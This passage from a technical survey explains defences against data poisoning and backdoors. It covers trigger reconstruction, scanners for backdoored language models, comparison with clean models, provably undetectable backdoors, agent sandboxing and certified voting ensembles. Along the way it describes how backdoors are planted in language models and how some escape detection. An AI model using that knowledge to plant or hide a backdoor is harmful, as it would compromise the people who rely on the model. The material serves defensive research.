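In this form, the method takes far too much computation for language models. Besides the 100,000 training runs, it needs a weight for every pair of examples, which is 2.5 billion weights for 50,000 images and 10¹⁸ for a billion documents. Other methods estimate an example's influence with less computation, but Khaddaj and colleagues knew of only one earlier study that discussed using them against backdoors, and its method required details of the attack that a defender usually lacks.

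### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no training data to inspect, but can try to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger. For each class in an image classifier, a program looks for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign that class to almost any image the pattern is added to. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the classifier may have a backdoor.

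This assumes that the trigger is small or has some other known form, which Khaddaj and colleagues' example of hats shows is not always true. False alarms are another problem. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports patterns that act like triggers in image models trained on clean data, including natural counterparts for most kinds of planted backdoor. A working trigger is therefore evidence of a weakness but does not prove that anyone poisoned the model.

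A language model can produce any text, so a defender cannot check every possible output for a backdoor. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner for these models in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. They assume that the model learned the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning, but they do not assume that the defender knows the trigger or the planted behaviour.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the signs the scanner uses. Models tend to memorise the poisoned examples in their training data, and some will reproduce pieces of them, including the trigger, when prompted with the markers that normally open a conversation. When the trigger is present, the model's attention (the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens influence the next one) concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes much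 less random if the backdoor has one fixed response. The scanner collects memorised text, extracts suspicious pieces, scores them for these signs and produces a ranked list of possible triggers.

The search is easier because the scanner does not have to find the exact trigger. Microsoft found that part of a trigger often works, and in some models a single token is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful answers. Other backdoors, such as the one Souly and colleagues planted near the end of pretraining, are more selective.

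Microsoft tested its scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Of these, 47 were backdoored, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*. The scanner detected 36 (88%) of the 41 backdoored models that had a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The other six backdoored models were trained to write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the scanner recovered a working trigger for most but not all of these six, and that it offers no formal guarantee.

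Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner with a false-alarm rate of about 20% would still produce no false alarms in 13 tests one time in twenty. Even a rate of 1% would be a problem in a public collection where one model in a thousand had a backdoor, because the scanner would produce about ten false alarms for each backdoored model. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner needs access to the weights, so a customer who can only send prompts to a commercial model cannot use it.

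### Comparing a model with a clean copy

The scanner also fails if the model has not memorised its poison. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, planted a backdoor that responded to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter, not to a fixed phrase. When they tried to extract the poison with Microsoft's method, only one of 512 outputs related to it.

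Their own method uses a second, public model that they assume to be clean. They fine-tune this model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity closely matches that of the suspect model. Ordinary prompts almost never include the trigger, so the second model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a larger set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the models' internal activity still differs. Prompts related to the trigger should rank near the top, where a person can look for a pattern.

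Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts for each suspect model. They scored the top ten groups on a scale where 1 means the groups most closely related to the backdoor come first. For eight models with planted backdoors, the scores were 0.30 to 0.74, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. The method therefore gives investigators useful leads, but its success depends on the prompts. In two of the eight models, prompts that narrowly missed the trigger differed from ordinary ones by less than one standard deviation. The researchers also specified some groups related to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain such prompts, which is less plausible for a rare string than for a popular book series.

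Haselhorst and colleagues tried one attack designed to evade the method and report that it could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. They planted their own backdoors by fine-tuning on data in which about 5% of the examples contained the trigger. The comparison may also fail for a backdoor learned from a few web pages, because developers often scrape the same pages and the supposedly clean model might have the backdoor too.

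Once someone knows the trigger, finding its effects inside a model is much easier. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language-switching backdoors in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and used the models' internal features to separate prompts containing the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not always control the response, so a developer who disables them may leave the backdoor working.

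### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits.

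Formally, the company runs a training procedure that returns a classifier h̃ and a key. Given the key and an input x, a second procedure produces a nearby input x′ with

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x),

where the two possible answers are +1 and −1. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h̃ from an honestly trained classifier.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove this in two forms. In the black-box form, the bank can submit inputs to the classifier but cannot read its code. The company adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, a code that proves who sent a message, and changes the answer if it does. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This works for any classifier, but someone who can read the code might notice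 the signature check.

In the white-box form, the bank sees everything, including the weights and the training data. The company uses the agreed data and follows the agreed algorithm, but secretly chooses the random numbers that training starts from. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. The paper constructs such backdoors for a method that trains a linear classifier on random features and for a network with one hidden layer. Both are simple compared with modern deep networks, so the proof is not evidence that deep learning is especially vulnerable.

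Both constructions require the attacker to control training or the finished classifier. Someone who publishes web pages does not choose the random numbers and cannot add a signature check to the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably be detectable, citing the success of spectral signatures. That is a weak reason, because spectral signatures often failed in Khaddaj and colleagues' tests. It is still an open question whether a web author could plant a provably undetectable backdoor.

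The proof matters most to people who use models trained by others. A customer could ask for a cryptographic proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure with properly chosen random numbers, although producing it takes considerably more work than the training. This cryptographic proof would not protect against poisoned web pages, because an honest trainer can follow the procedure exactly on poisoned data.

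### Records of origin and rewriting

If developers cannot recognise poison by its content, they can record where each document came from and rely more on sources they trust. Content hashes can complement these provenance records. A developer who finds one poisoned document can also use the records to look for others from the same site or account.

Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where visitors can comment without an account, which by their counts make up less than 1% of pages. They also suggest comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier. Both measures take little effort, but neither distinguishes planted comments from honest ones, and neither helps when an attacker owns the site. Hu and colleagues suggest giving less weight to anonymous web text in general. This would make poisoning harder, but it could leave too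 little text for pretraining.

Developers can rewrite web text before training without judging its source. Graf and colleagues found that a trigger survived rewriting in 6.7% of documents. At that rate, an attacker would need about 3,700 documents for 250 to keep the trigger. The harmful answers paired with it survived in 70% of documents. Rewriting might also do little against Hu and colleagues' poison, which states a rule in fluent prose, because a faithful paraphrase would preserve the rule. Graf and colleagues did not test that kind of poison, but most of the fluent false claims they tested survived.

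### Limits on what an agent may do

Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what an agent does than to guarantee clean training data. Their backdoor, whatever its trigger, causes harm only when the agent's command runs. A developer can run the agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment), give it only the permissions its task needs, and require a person to approve risky commands. Another program can check each command before it runs.

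*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* makes the same point about authority. An agent that cannot write to a file system cannot delete the files in it, and a model on an isolated computer cannot send data out, whatever its weights encode. The paper also recommends keeping backups out of the agent's reach, because an organisation may run many copies of the same agent and one trigger could affect them all.

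These limits work as well against prompt injection and ordinary mistakes as against poisoning, so nobody has to determine whether the model was poisoned. But they make agents slower and less useful, and a person who has to approve hundreds of harmless commands may stop reading them. They also offer little protection when the harm is in the work the user asked for. A coding agent needs permission to write code, for example, and a backdoor could make it add a subtle security flaw. Hu and colleagues leave open whether pretraining poison can plant such behaviour as durably as it can plant a fixed command.

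## How simple learners and voting ensembles get a proven guarantee

Filters and scanners can miss poison that nobody has thought of. A certificate also covers unknown attacks, because it is a proof about every training set within a stated distance of the one in use.

### What a certificate proves

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, measure the distance between two training sets, T and U, by counting the examples that are in one set but not the other. This is the number of additions and removals that would turn T into U, written |T ⊖ U|. Let f(T, x) be the prediction for the input x after training on T. A certificate with radius ρ states that

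f(U, x) = f(T, x) for every U with |T ⊖ U| ≤ ρ.

Each certificate applies to one input and has its own radius. It guarantees that the prediction stays the same, but not that the prediction is correct. Researchers therefore report the certified fraction, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with at least a given radius.

A failed attack is much weaker evidence of robustness than a certificate. If 50 poisoned examples leave a prediction unchanged, a different 50 might still change it. A certificate with a radius of 50 covers every choice of 50 examples, even by an attacker who knows the training data and the algorithm. The radius is only a lower bound, so the prediction may withstand many more changes.

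Steinhardt and colleagues (2017) also used the term "certified defense", but for a guarantee of average accuracy. As Levine and Feizi point out, this guarantee assumes that training and test data come from similar distributions, and it does not cover any particular input. An attacker could therefore get one chosen photograph misclassified without violating the guarantee.

Other proofs cover altered inputs to a model that has already been trained. They show, for example, that no small change to a photograph can make the model assign it to a different class. They do not cover what the model would have predicted after training on different data.

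### Counting neighbours

In an ordinary neural network, a changed example affects the parameters at one training step, and every later step starts from those parameters. A proof would have to account for the effect through the rest of training. Some simple learners have far fewer steps between a training example and a prediction.

A nearest-neighbour rule has no training steps at all. It finds the k training examples most similar to the input, and each of them votes for its own label. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, derived a certificate by counting how many votes must change. At worst, a poisoned example replaces a neighbour that votes for the winning label, a, with one that votes for the runner-up, b. Adding an example can be enough to do this, because a new neighbour pushes out the farthest of the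 k. Each poisoned example therefore reduces the gap between the two vote counts, s_a and s_b, by at most two. The prediction stays the same for up to

⌈(s_a − s_b + t) / 2⌉ − 1

poisoned examples, where the brackets mean rounding up and t is 1 if a wins ties and 0 if b does. If 3,000 of 5,000 neighbours vote for a and 1,000 for b, the radius is 1,000, or 999 if b wins ties. Jia and colleagues count an altered example as one change, like an added or removed one.

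With a single neighbour, the radius is always zero, because the attacker can add a copy of the input with the wrong label. A larger k allows larger radii, but it also gives votes to less similar examples, which lowered accuracy on clean data in Jia and colleagues' tests.

The nearest-neighbour rule gives each training example at most one vote, however extreme its features are. Simplicity alone does not protect a learner from poisoning, because the linear classifiers that Peinemann and colleagues attacked are also simple, yet a single poisoned example with large enough features can move their whole boundary.

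Linear classifiers can get a certificate in another way if the attacker changes only labels. Levine and Feizi describe a method by Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) that is equivalent to training many classifiers, each on a copy of the data with some labels flipped at random, and taking their consensus. A few malicious flips make little difference among so many random ones. For linear classifiers, Rosenfeld and colleagues could calculate the consensus with a formula instead of training all the classifiers.

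Jia and colleagues also studied a version of the nearest-neighbour rule in which every training example within a fixed distance of the input votes. This version allows a proof about several inputs together. If the rule correctly gives two inputs different labels, a training example can support only one of those labels, so removing it weakens only one prediction. Three poisoned examples might then be able to change either prediction but not both. Certifying each input separately would guarantee neither prediction, although at least one must survive. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, considering inputs jointly raised the guaranteed accuracy against 1,000 poisoned examples by 15.1 percentage points.

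The rule works well only if similar things have similar features. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using features from the image-and-text model CLIP raised the guaranteed accuracy against 500 poisoned examples by 43.0 points. Jia and colleagues assumed that nobody had poisoned CLIP, so their certificate covers the labelled examples that vote but not the web data CLIP learned from.

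### Training a decision tree on every possible set at once

Training a decision tree relies mostly on counts. The program tries yes-or-no questions, such as whether a feature is at most 10, and picks the one that splits the examples into groups with the least mixed labels. It repeats this within each group down to a chosen depth. A new input follows the answers down the tree and gets the most common label in the group it reaches.

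Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, assume that a training set T includes up to n examples added by an attacker. The clean set is then T with at most n examples removed. If the trees trained on every such subset give an input the same label, the attacker can't have changed that label. But the number of subsets soon grows too large to train a tree on each. Removing up to two examples from a set of 13 gives 92 possible subsets, while removing up to ten from a set of 1,000 gives about 10²³.

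Their tool, Antidote, represents all these subsets by the pair (T, n) and trains on the pair, using ranges in place of single numbers. For a question that splits the examples into groups A and B, an ordinary tree learner calculates the score

|A| G(A) + |B| G(B), with G = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ),

where |A| is the number of examples in A and pᵢ is the share of a group that has label i. G is zero if all the labels in a group agree, so a lower score is better. Antidote calculates a range that contains the score for every subset. If the ranges of several questions overlap so that any of them might be the best, it keeps them all. It then follows only the branches that the input would take. At the end it has a range for each label's share, and the proof succeeds if one label's lowest possible share is above every other label's highest.

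Drews and colleagues illustrate this with 13 training examples, each with one numerical feature and a white or black label. Up to two may be poisoned, and there are 92 possible training sets after removing up to two examples. Splitting by whether the feature is at most 10 is a best split for every set. An input with the value 5 falls in a group that has seven white and two black examples before any are removed. The group is still five-sevenths white if two white examples are removed, and entirely white if both black ones are. White therefore makes up 71% to 100% of the group and black at most 29%, so all 92 trees label the input white.

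Antidote's ranges can be wider than necessary, so a completed proof is reliable but a failed one is inconclusive. Much of the imprecision arises when several questions might be the best, because each sends a different group of examples along with the input. Antidote can merge these groups, which is fast but loses precision. In one small case, merging two possible groups gives back the original nine examples, but with up to five poisoned instead of up to one. Antidote can also follow each group separately, which is more precise but multiplies the work at every level of the tree.

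Drews and colleagues tested Antidote on five datasets. The table shows the average time per input when Antidote followed groups separately and allowed for up to about 0.5% of the examples being poisoned.

| Task | Training examples | Accuracy at depth 3 | Time at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris species | 120 | 90.0% | 0.1 s |
| Breast masses in mammograms | 664 | 81.9% | 0.2 s |
| Breast tumours (Wisconsin) | 456 | 92.9% | 26 s |
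| Digits 1 and 7, black and white | 13,007 | 97.8% | 32 s |
| Digits 1 and 7, grey levels | 13,007 | 98.3% | Over an hour, even at 0.05% |

On greyscale digits with trees of depth two, Antidote proved the predictions for 38 of 100 test images against up to 64 poisoned examples, about 0.5% of the training set. Each proof covered more than 10¹⁷⁴ training sets and took about 800 seconds on average. For one image of a 7, a proof covering 192 poisoned examples took 90 seconds. On black-and-white digits at depth three, Antidote proved 52 of 100 predictions against 64 poisoned examples when it followed groups separately, but only 15 when it merged them. Following groups separately took half a second on average at depth two and 933 seconds at depth four.

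These proofs cover only added examples. An attacker who deletes genuine examples or changes their labels is outside Drews and colleagues' assumptions.

### Why an ordinary random forest is harder

Each tree that votes in a random forest usually trains on a random sample of the data. Drews and colleagues mention forests as a reason for studying trees but prove results only for single trees.

Counting votes does not give an ordinary forest a useful certificate either. If each tree trains on n random draws from n examples, with repeats allowed, any given example appears in about 63% of the samples. In the worst case, one poisoned example could change about 63% of the votes and overturn even a unanimous decision. Levine and Feizi make the same objection to ensembles whose voters each train on half the data. Severi and colleagues' backdoor attacks on malware classifiers worked on random forests,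 which also shows that voting alone does not stop poisoning. For a useful worst-case guarantee, each example must reach only a few voters.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi let each example reach exactly one voter. Their method has three steps:

1. A hash function turns each training example into a whole number. The remainder after dividing this number by k assigns the example to one of k parts.
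2. The developer trains one model on each part.
3. Each model votes on the class of a new input, and the class with the most votes wins. The classes have numbers, and the lower number wins a tie.

The hash must depend only on the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values. If a program instead assigned examples to parts in rotation, inserting one at the start would move all the others to different parts. Each model must likewise depend only on the contents of its part, so Levine and Feizi sorted the examples before training and fixed the random numbers that training used.

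The proof takes only a few lines. Adding or removing one example changes only the part that its hash selects. The other k − 1 parts contain the same examples as before, so they produce the same models, which cast the same votes. One change to the training set therefore changes at most one vote, and ρ changes alter at most ρ votes. In the worst case, all of these votes move from the winner, c, to a rival, c′. If n_c and n_c′ are the original vote counts, c still wins as long as

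n_c − ρ ≥ n_c′ + ρ + t,

where t is 1 if c′ would win a tie against c and 0 otherwise. The largest ρ that satisfies this for every rival is the certified radius:

ρ = ⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + t)) / 2⌋.

The brackets mean rounding down, and the maximum is over all rivals. The radius is half the winning margin, rounded down, after subtracting one from the margin if the rival wins ties.

Suppose 250 models vote, with 160 votes for the winner, 60 for the runner-up and 30 for other classes. Fifty changes could at worst produce a tie at 110 votes each. Ties go to the class with the lower number, so the radius is 50 if that class is the winner. If it is the runner-up, the radius is 49, since 49 changes leave the winner ahead 111 to 109.

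Altering an example counts as two changes because it removes the old version and adds a new one, which the hash may put in a different part. A radius of 50 therefore covers 25 altered examples, and a radius of 49 covers 24.

The proof doesn't depend on how the models learn, so they can be decision trees or deep networks. It makes the worst-case assumption that one poisoned example gives the attacker full control of the model trained on it. The guarantee therefore holds even if the attacker knows the hash and aims each poisoned example at a different part. If he puts a thousand examples in the same part, he still controls only one vote. The radius can't exceed k/2, and it reaches that maximum only when the vote is unanimous. Using more models raises the maximum but leaves each with fewer training examples, which makes it less accurate.

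Jia and colleagues report that, against 1,000 poisoned digits, their nearest-neighbour vote had a guaranteed accuracy 40.8 percentage points higher than Deep Partition Aggregation. That gap depends heavily on how changes to the training data are counted. The Deep Partition Aggregation ensemble in their comparison had 2,500 voters, so it could guarantee a prediction against at most 1,250 changes. Altering 1,000 examples counts as 2,000 changes, so the ensemble could not have certified any image. If the attacker could only add examples, 1,000 additions would count as 1,000 changes, which is within the ensemble's limit.

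Levine and Feizi also adapted their method to attackers who can change only labels. Each model can then learn from all the images while using only the labels in its own part. In an extreme case, they sorted 13,007 images of 1s and 7s into two clusters by appearance and gave each model a single labelled image. The model assigned that image's label to its cluster and the other label to the other cluster. The ensemble was 95.5% accurate, and each correct prediction had a certified radius of 5,952 label changes, or nearly 46% of the labels. The radius was this large because the labels were needed only to identify which cluster was which, and an overwhelming majority of the models agreed. The certificate does not cover attackers who can add images, which might shift the clusters.

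### Why the guarantee covers backdoors

The developer calculates the radius from the votes on the actual input, including any trigger in it. The calculation is valid even if the received training set is poisoned, because the distance between two sets is the same in both directions. If the received set gives a radius of 50 and the attacker made at most 50 changes, the clean set would have given the same prediction for the same input.

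Suppose that without poisoning, 160 of the 250 models would classify a stop sign with a sticker as a stop sign, and 60 would classify it as a speed limit sign. An attacker adds 60 poisoned examples, each of which switches one vote from stop sign to speed limit sign. The developer now sees 120 votes for the speed limit sign and 100 for the stop sign, so the radius is at most 10. The certificate is still correct, because it covers at most 10 changes and the attacker made 60. A small radius is not evidence of poisoning, though, since any hard image can produce a close vote.

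The certificate compares the predictions that two training sets produce on the same input, so it does not cover any effect the sticker has by itself. If the sticker hides part of the sign, models trained on clean data may make the same mistake.

### Bagging

Bagging trains each voter on a random sample of the training set, and Jia, Cao and Gong derived certificates for it in 2020. An example can be in several samples, so the proof has to limit the chance that a voter's sample contains any poison. Levine and Feizi calculate this chance for a similar method that draws samples without repeats. If an attacker changes r of m labels and each voter sees s of them, it is

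1 − C(m − r, s) / C(m, s),

where C(m, s) is the number of ways to choose s labels from m. The prediction is safe if the winner's share of the vote exceeds the runner-up's by more than twice this amount. With 60,000 labels, 200 of them changed, and samples of 50, the chance is 15.4%. If the voters instead used separate parts of the same size, up to 16.7% of them could see a changed label, so random sampling requires a slightly smaller margin.

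The theory refers to the vote over all possible samples, but a developer can train models on only some of them. The developer has to estimate the vote shares, so the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) points out that the risk of at least one wrong certificate grows as a deployed model handles more inputs.

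### Finite Aggregation

Wang and colleagues' own method also reuses examples, but it assigns them to models by a fixed plan, so nothing has to be estimated. It splits the data into kd small parts and gives each part to d of kd models, so each model still trains on about 1/k of the data. One changed example can affect d of the kd models, which is the same share of the vote as one model in k.

The gain comes from looking at how those d models actually vote. A model that already votes for the runner-up can't be turned further in its favour. One that votes for a third class can narrow the gap by only one vote, while one that votes for the winner can narrow it by two. For part j, let p_c(j) and p_c′(j) be the shares of its d models that vote for the winner and the runner-up. Changing an example in that part reduces the margin, as a share of all votes, by at most

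(1 + p_c(j) − p_c′(j)) / k.

To allow for an attacker who picks the best parts to attack, the certificate adds up the largest of these reductions until they use up the margin. The expression in brackets is never above 2, the value that Deep Partition Aggregation always uses, so the new bound is at least as good for the same set of votes.

In the earlier example, the margin was 100 of 250 votes, or 40%. Suppose a developer using Finite Aggregation with k = 250 and d = 16 gets the same margin from 4,000 models. If the most damaging parts to poison each have 14 models voting for the winner and two for the runner-up, each change reduces the margin by at most 1.75/250 of the vote, and the radius rises from 50 to 57. In Wang and colleagues' tests with neural-network voters, the method raised certified fractions by up to 4.77 percentage points but required training d times as many models.

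### Run-off Election

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) changes how votes are counted instead of how the models are trained. An image classifier gives every class a score, but an ordinary vote uses only its first choice. In a run-off, the first round selects the two classes with the most votes, and in the second round every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

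Suppose again that the first round gives 160 votes to the winner and 60 to the runner-up, while the other 30 models all vote for a third class. If 25 of those 30 models rank the winner above the runner-up, the second round ends 185 to 65. Half the margin rises from 50 to 60.

The attacker also has more ways to win, and the certificate must cover each of them. He can lift both other classes above the winner in the first round, which would take about 77 changes because each changed vote helps only one of them. He can also get the third class into the second round in place of the runner-up and make it win there. Overtaking the runner-up takes only about 15 changes, but if 200 of the 250 models prefer the original winner to the third class, winning the second round takes about 75. The route that needs the fewest changes determines the radius, which is therefore 60, or 59 if the runner-up wins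 ties.

A run-off can also reduce the radius. If all 30 models voted for the runner-up, the second round would end 160 to 90 and the radius would fall to 35. Rezaei and colleagues found that the run-off slightly lowered accuracy on clean data, because the second round counts votes from models that are unsure about the input. Against larger attacks, adding a run-off to Finite Aggregation raised certified fractions by up to 4.79 percentage points without further training.

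Rezaei and colleagues claimed the best certificates of this kind as of 2023. Their strongest version for CIFAR-10 trained 32 models on each part of the 50,000-image training set and certified nearly half of the test images against 20 changes to that set.

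## Why the guarantee weakens or disappears for deep networks

Deep Partition Aggregation can use any models as voters, including deep networks. But k voters allow a certified radius of at most k/2, so the developer has to trade accuracy for a larger certificate.

### Neural networks as voters

Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off with small image-recognition networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The median radius in the table is the largest number of added or removed training images for which at least half of the test predictions are still both correct and certified.

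| Dataset | Voters | Images per voter | Accuracy of one voter | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
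| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

On MNIST, voters that had seen about two examples of each digit were right only half the time, but their vote was right 93.4% of the time. This can happen when the wrong votes are spread over many classes. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs vary much more than handwritten digits, going from 50 to 250 voters raised the highest possible radius from 25 to 125 but lowered the median radius from 9 to 5, because the margins shrank. With 1,000 voters, the vote was wrong on more than half of the images, so no radius could cover half of them.

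Nine images are 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and a radius of nine covers only four altered images.

The radius is much larger against an attacker who can change only labels. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 voters had a median radius of 392 label changes and an accuracy of 89.0%. A single deep network first learned features from all the images without their labels. It did most of the learning, so each voter could be a linear classifier trained on those features with only about 50 labelled images. The certificate assumes that the images the network learned from are clean.

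### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed that the task itself limits how much poison any defence can tolerate. Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately. They conjecture that in a training set of N examples, no defence can tolerate more than about

N / n

poisoned ones, give or take a constant factor. The attacker in the conjecture knows how clean data are distributed and can both add and remove examples.

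The formal version concerns a single input, and n is the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner gives that input its most probable label with at least a fixed probability. The conjecture is that an attacker can reduce the chance of that label to the level of guessing by changing, on average, a number of examples proportional to N/n. Intuitively, if N/n examples are poisoned, a random sample of n examples contains one of them on average, so the learner can't assume that a sample large enough to learn from is clean.

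Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture in a few simple cases. In one, there are m unrelated inputs, each with its own label, so the learner can only memorise. It has to see an input to know its label, so it needs on the order of m random examples. A training set of N examples contains about N/m copies of any given input, and an attacker who relabels them all controls the label the learner gives it. Wang and colleagues also prove the conjecture when the examples of each class follow a bell curve around a central point, but it remains unproven for real images.

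The conjecture fits the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10 well. In the settings with the largest median radius, a CIFAR-10 voter used 50 times as much data as an MNIST voter to reach broadly similar accuracy, and the median radius was about 57 times smaller. The training sets are similar in size, so the conjecture would predict a difference roughly this large.

If the conjecture is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the voters use data as efficiently as possible. Improving certificates would then mean finding learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the voters on more varied distortions of the same images. On CIFAR-10, the voters then reached the same accuracy with half as much data, and the ensemble tolerated about twice as many changes at a similar certified accuracy. On GTSRB, the voters needed a quarter to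 a third of the data, and the ensemble tolerated more than three times as many changes.

Wang and colleagues also examined why the nearest-neighbour vote of Jia and colleagues had tolerated more poison than Deep Partition Aggregation in some tests. The nearest-neighbour vote had used ready-made image features that describe the directions of edges. When Wang and colleagues built Deep Partition Aggregation's voters on the same features, it became about as robust. The advantage therefore came mostly from the features, which reduced the amount of data needed.

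*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture may overestimate the threat from attacks meant to cause general damage. The conjecture applies to each test input separately, as if the attacker could choose new poison for each one. A real attacker has to use the same poisoned set against all of them, and one set might not be able to spoil many predictions at once.

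The conjecture limits how much poisoning the best possible defence can tolerate, and ordinary training can do far worse. The tolerable number of poisoned samples, N/n, grows with the training set, whereas about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor a model at every size Souly and colleagues tested. A larger training set could therefore make a stronger defence possible without making an undefended model harder to poison.

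### Accuracy, training time and prediction time

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, found that training time need not be an obstacle to using hundreds of networks. They used ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. For an ensemble of k networks, they divided the width of each network's layers by √k. Computation grows roughly with the square of the width, so this should keep the total computation for a prediction about the same as for one large network.

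| Voters | Highest possible radius | Accuracy | Correct class among 100 guesses | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 52.5% | 97.0% | 5.3 hours | 15 s |
| 3 | 1 | 35.9% | 92.7% | 3.7 hours | 29 s |
| 7 | 3 | 26.0% | 88.7% | 3.0 hours | 47 s |
| 16 | 8 | 18.3% | 83.2% | 2.9 hours | 119 s |

Training became faster because each network was smaller and saw fewer images. Prediction became slower, partly because some of the computation for 1,000 classes doesn't shrink with the square of the width. The main drawback was that accuracy was 16.6 percentage points lower with three voters than with a single network, even though three voters can never guarantee a prediction against more than one change.

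Most of this loss came from splitting the data rather than from narrowing the layers. When Wang and Feizi trained a single network as narrow as those in an ensemble of four on all the data, it reached 50.7%, only 1.8 points below the wide network. The ensemble of four reached 32.1%. The loss was smaller on the easier task of including the correct class among 100 guesses. Wang and Feizi suggest estimating how many networks an ensemble can have by dividing the size of the training set by the number of examples one network needs for the desired accuracy.

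Voting can also help against more poison than the certificate covers. Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor triggered by a black square and measured how often the model assigned validation images containing the square to the attacker's class. With 32 poisoned images, this attack success rate was 70.3% against a single network and 22.5% against 16 voters, although the certificate for 16 voters covers at most eight changes. Each voter received only two poisoned images on average, often too few for it to learn the backdoor. With a one-pixel trigger and 1,281 poisoned images, the rate was 67.4% against the single network and 0.35% against the 16 voters.

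Splitting the data keeps the poisoning rate the same for each voter but reduces the number of poisoned examples it trains on. It therefore works best against attacks that depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than the rate, as attacks on language models seem to. But with 384 images carrying the black square, the attack succeeded more than 97% of the time against both the single network and the 16 voters.

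### From choosing a class to writing text

Certifying a language model's prediction against 250 added documents by vote would require at least 500 voters, even if they always agreed. Splitting the 260 billion tokens in Souly and colleagues' largest training set among 500 voters would give each one 520 million. At the study's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, each voter would have 26 million parameters, less than a twentieth as many as the study's smallest model. A vote among models this small would be unlikely to match one large model on tasks that none of the small models can do.

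Generated text creates a further problem because a language model makes a new choice at every token. Suppose 100 models vote on each token, and each continues from the text chosen so far. A certificate for the exact text is only as strong as the closest of these votes. If 45 models choose "large" and 40 choose "big", the certificate can cover at most two changes, even if every other vote is unanimous. Close votes are common in ordinary prose because there are many ways to say the same thing.

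Most users don't care whether the model writes "large" or "big", but they do care whether it writes a harmful command. Suppose none of the 100 models votes for the harmful token. To make that token win, the attacker has to switch votes to it from both "large" and "big" until it has more than either. This takes at least 29 changed votes, so a proof that only rules out the harmful token can cover 28 changes instead of two.

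*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) makes a similar distinction between stability and validity. It argues that earlier certificates don't fit text generation, because they guarantee only that a classification stays the same, while the main danger is a targeted change to something harmful. It presents the first framework for certifying generated text against poisoning, and reports more than 90% validity certification against up to nine poisoned examples, over stretches of at least 20 tokens. It also certifies the validity of an agent's tool calls when 0.5% of the data is poisoned.

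These results are useful for small, curated datasets, but nine examples are far fewer than 250 documents, and 20 tokens are about one sentence. Longer text is harder to certify because a harmless change in an early word can affect all the votes that follow, so a proof has to cover many possible continuations. The developer must also specify in advance which outputs count as harmful. This is easier for a tool call, which is short and has a fixed format, than for advice or a program with a subtle flaw.

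### How far poison can push a single network

Developers usually want one large model trained on all the data. To certify it, they need to bound the effect of poison on the whole sequence of training steps.

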